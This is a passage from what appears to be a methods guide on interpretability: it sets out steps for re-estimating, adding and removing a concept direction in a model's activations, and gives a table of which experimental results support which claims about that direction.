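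4. Re-estimate the direction in each new context, including late in a conversation. Compare the directions after allowing for noise, and test whether the original still separates the classes.
5. Repeat the layer choice on resampled data and report the range of layers selected.
6. Add the direction at several layers, with the same side effect on neutral text. Compare it with directions for unrelated concepts, and compare layers only with controls at a similar depth.
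7. Remove the direction, setting its score to a typical value. If the behaviour survives, estimate a new direction from the altered activations and remove both.

The table shows what different results support. "Detects" means that the direction still separates the classes when the confounds do not.

| Stable | Detects | Adding works | Removing works | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
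| No | No | – | – | No claim about a direction without more data |
| No | Yes | – | – | The concept is readable, but the data do not determine its direction |
| Yes | No | – | – | The direction probably tracks a confound or a feature of the original context |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The concept is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses this direction |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The direction can control the behaviour, but the model may have another copy of the information or may not normally use this pathway |
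| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The behaviour depends on the direction, but more of it is not enough, or the test prompts leave little room for an increase |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, at most layers | Yes, at most layers | The model uses the direction in the tested contexts, but the concept has no particular location |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, at a few layers | Yes, at the same layers | The direction's effect is localised to those layers, for the tested prompts, token positions and outputs |
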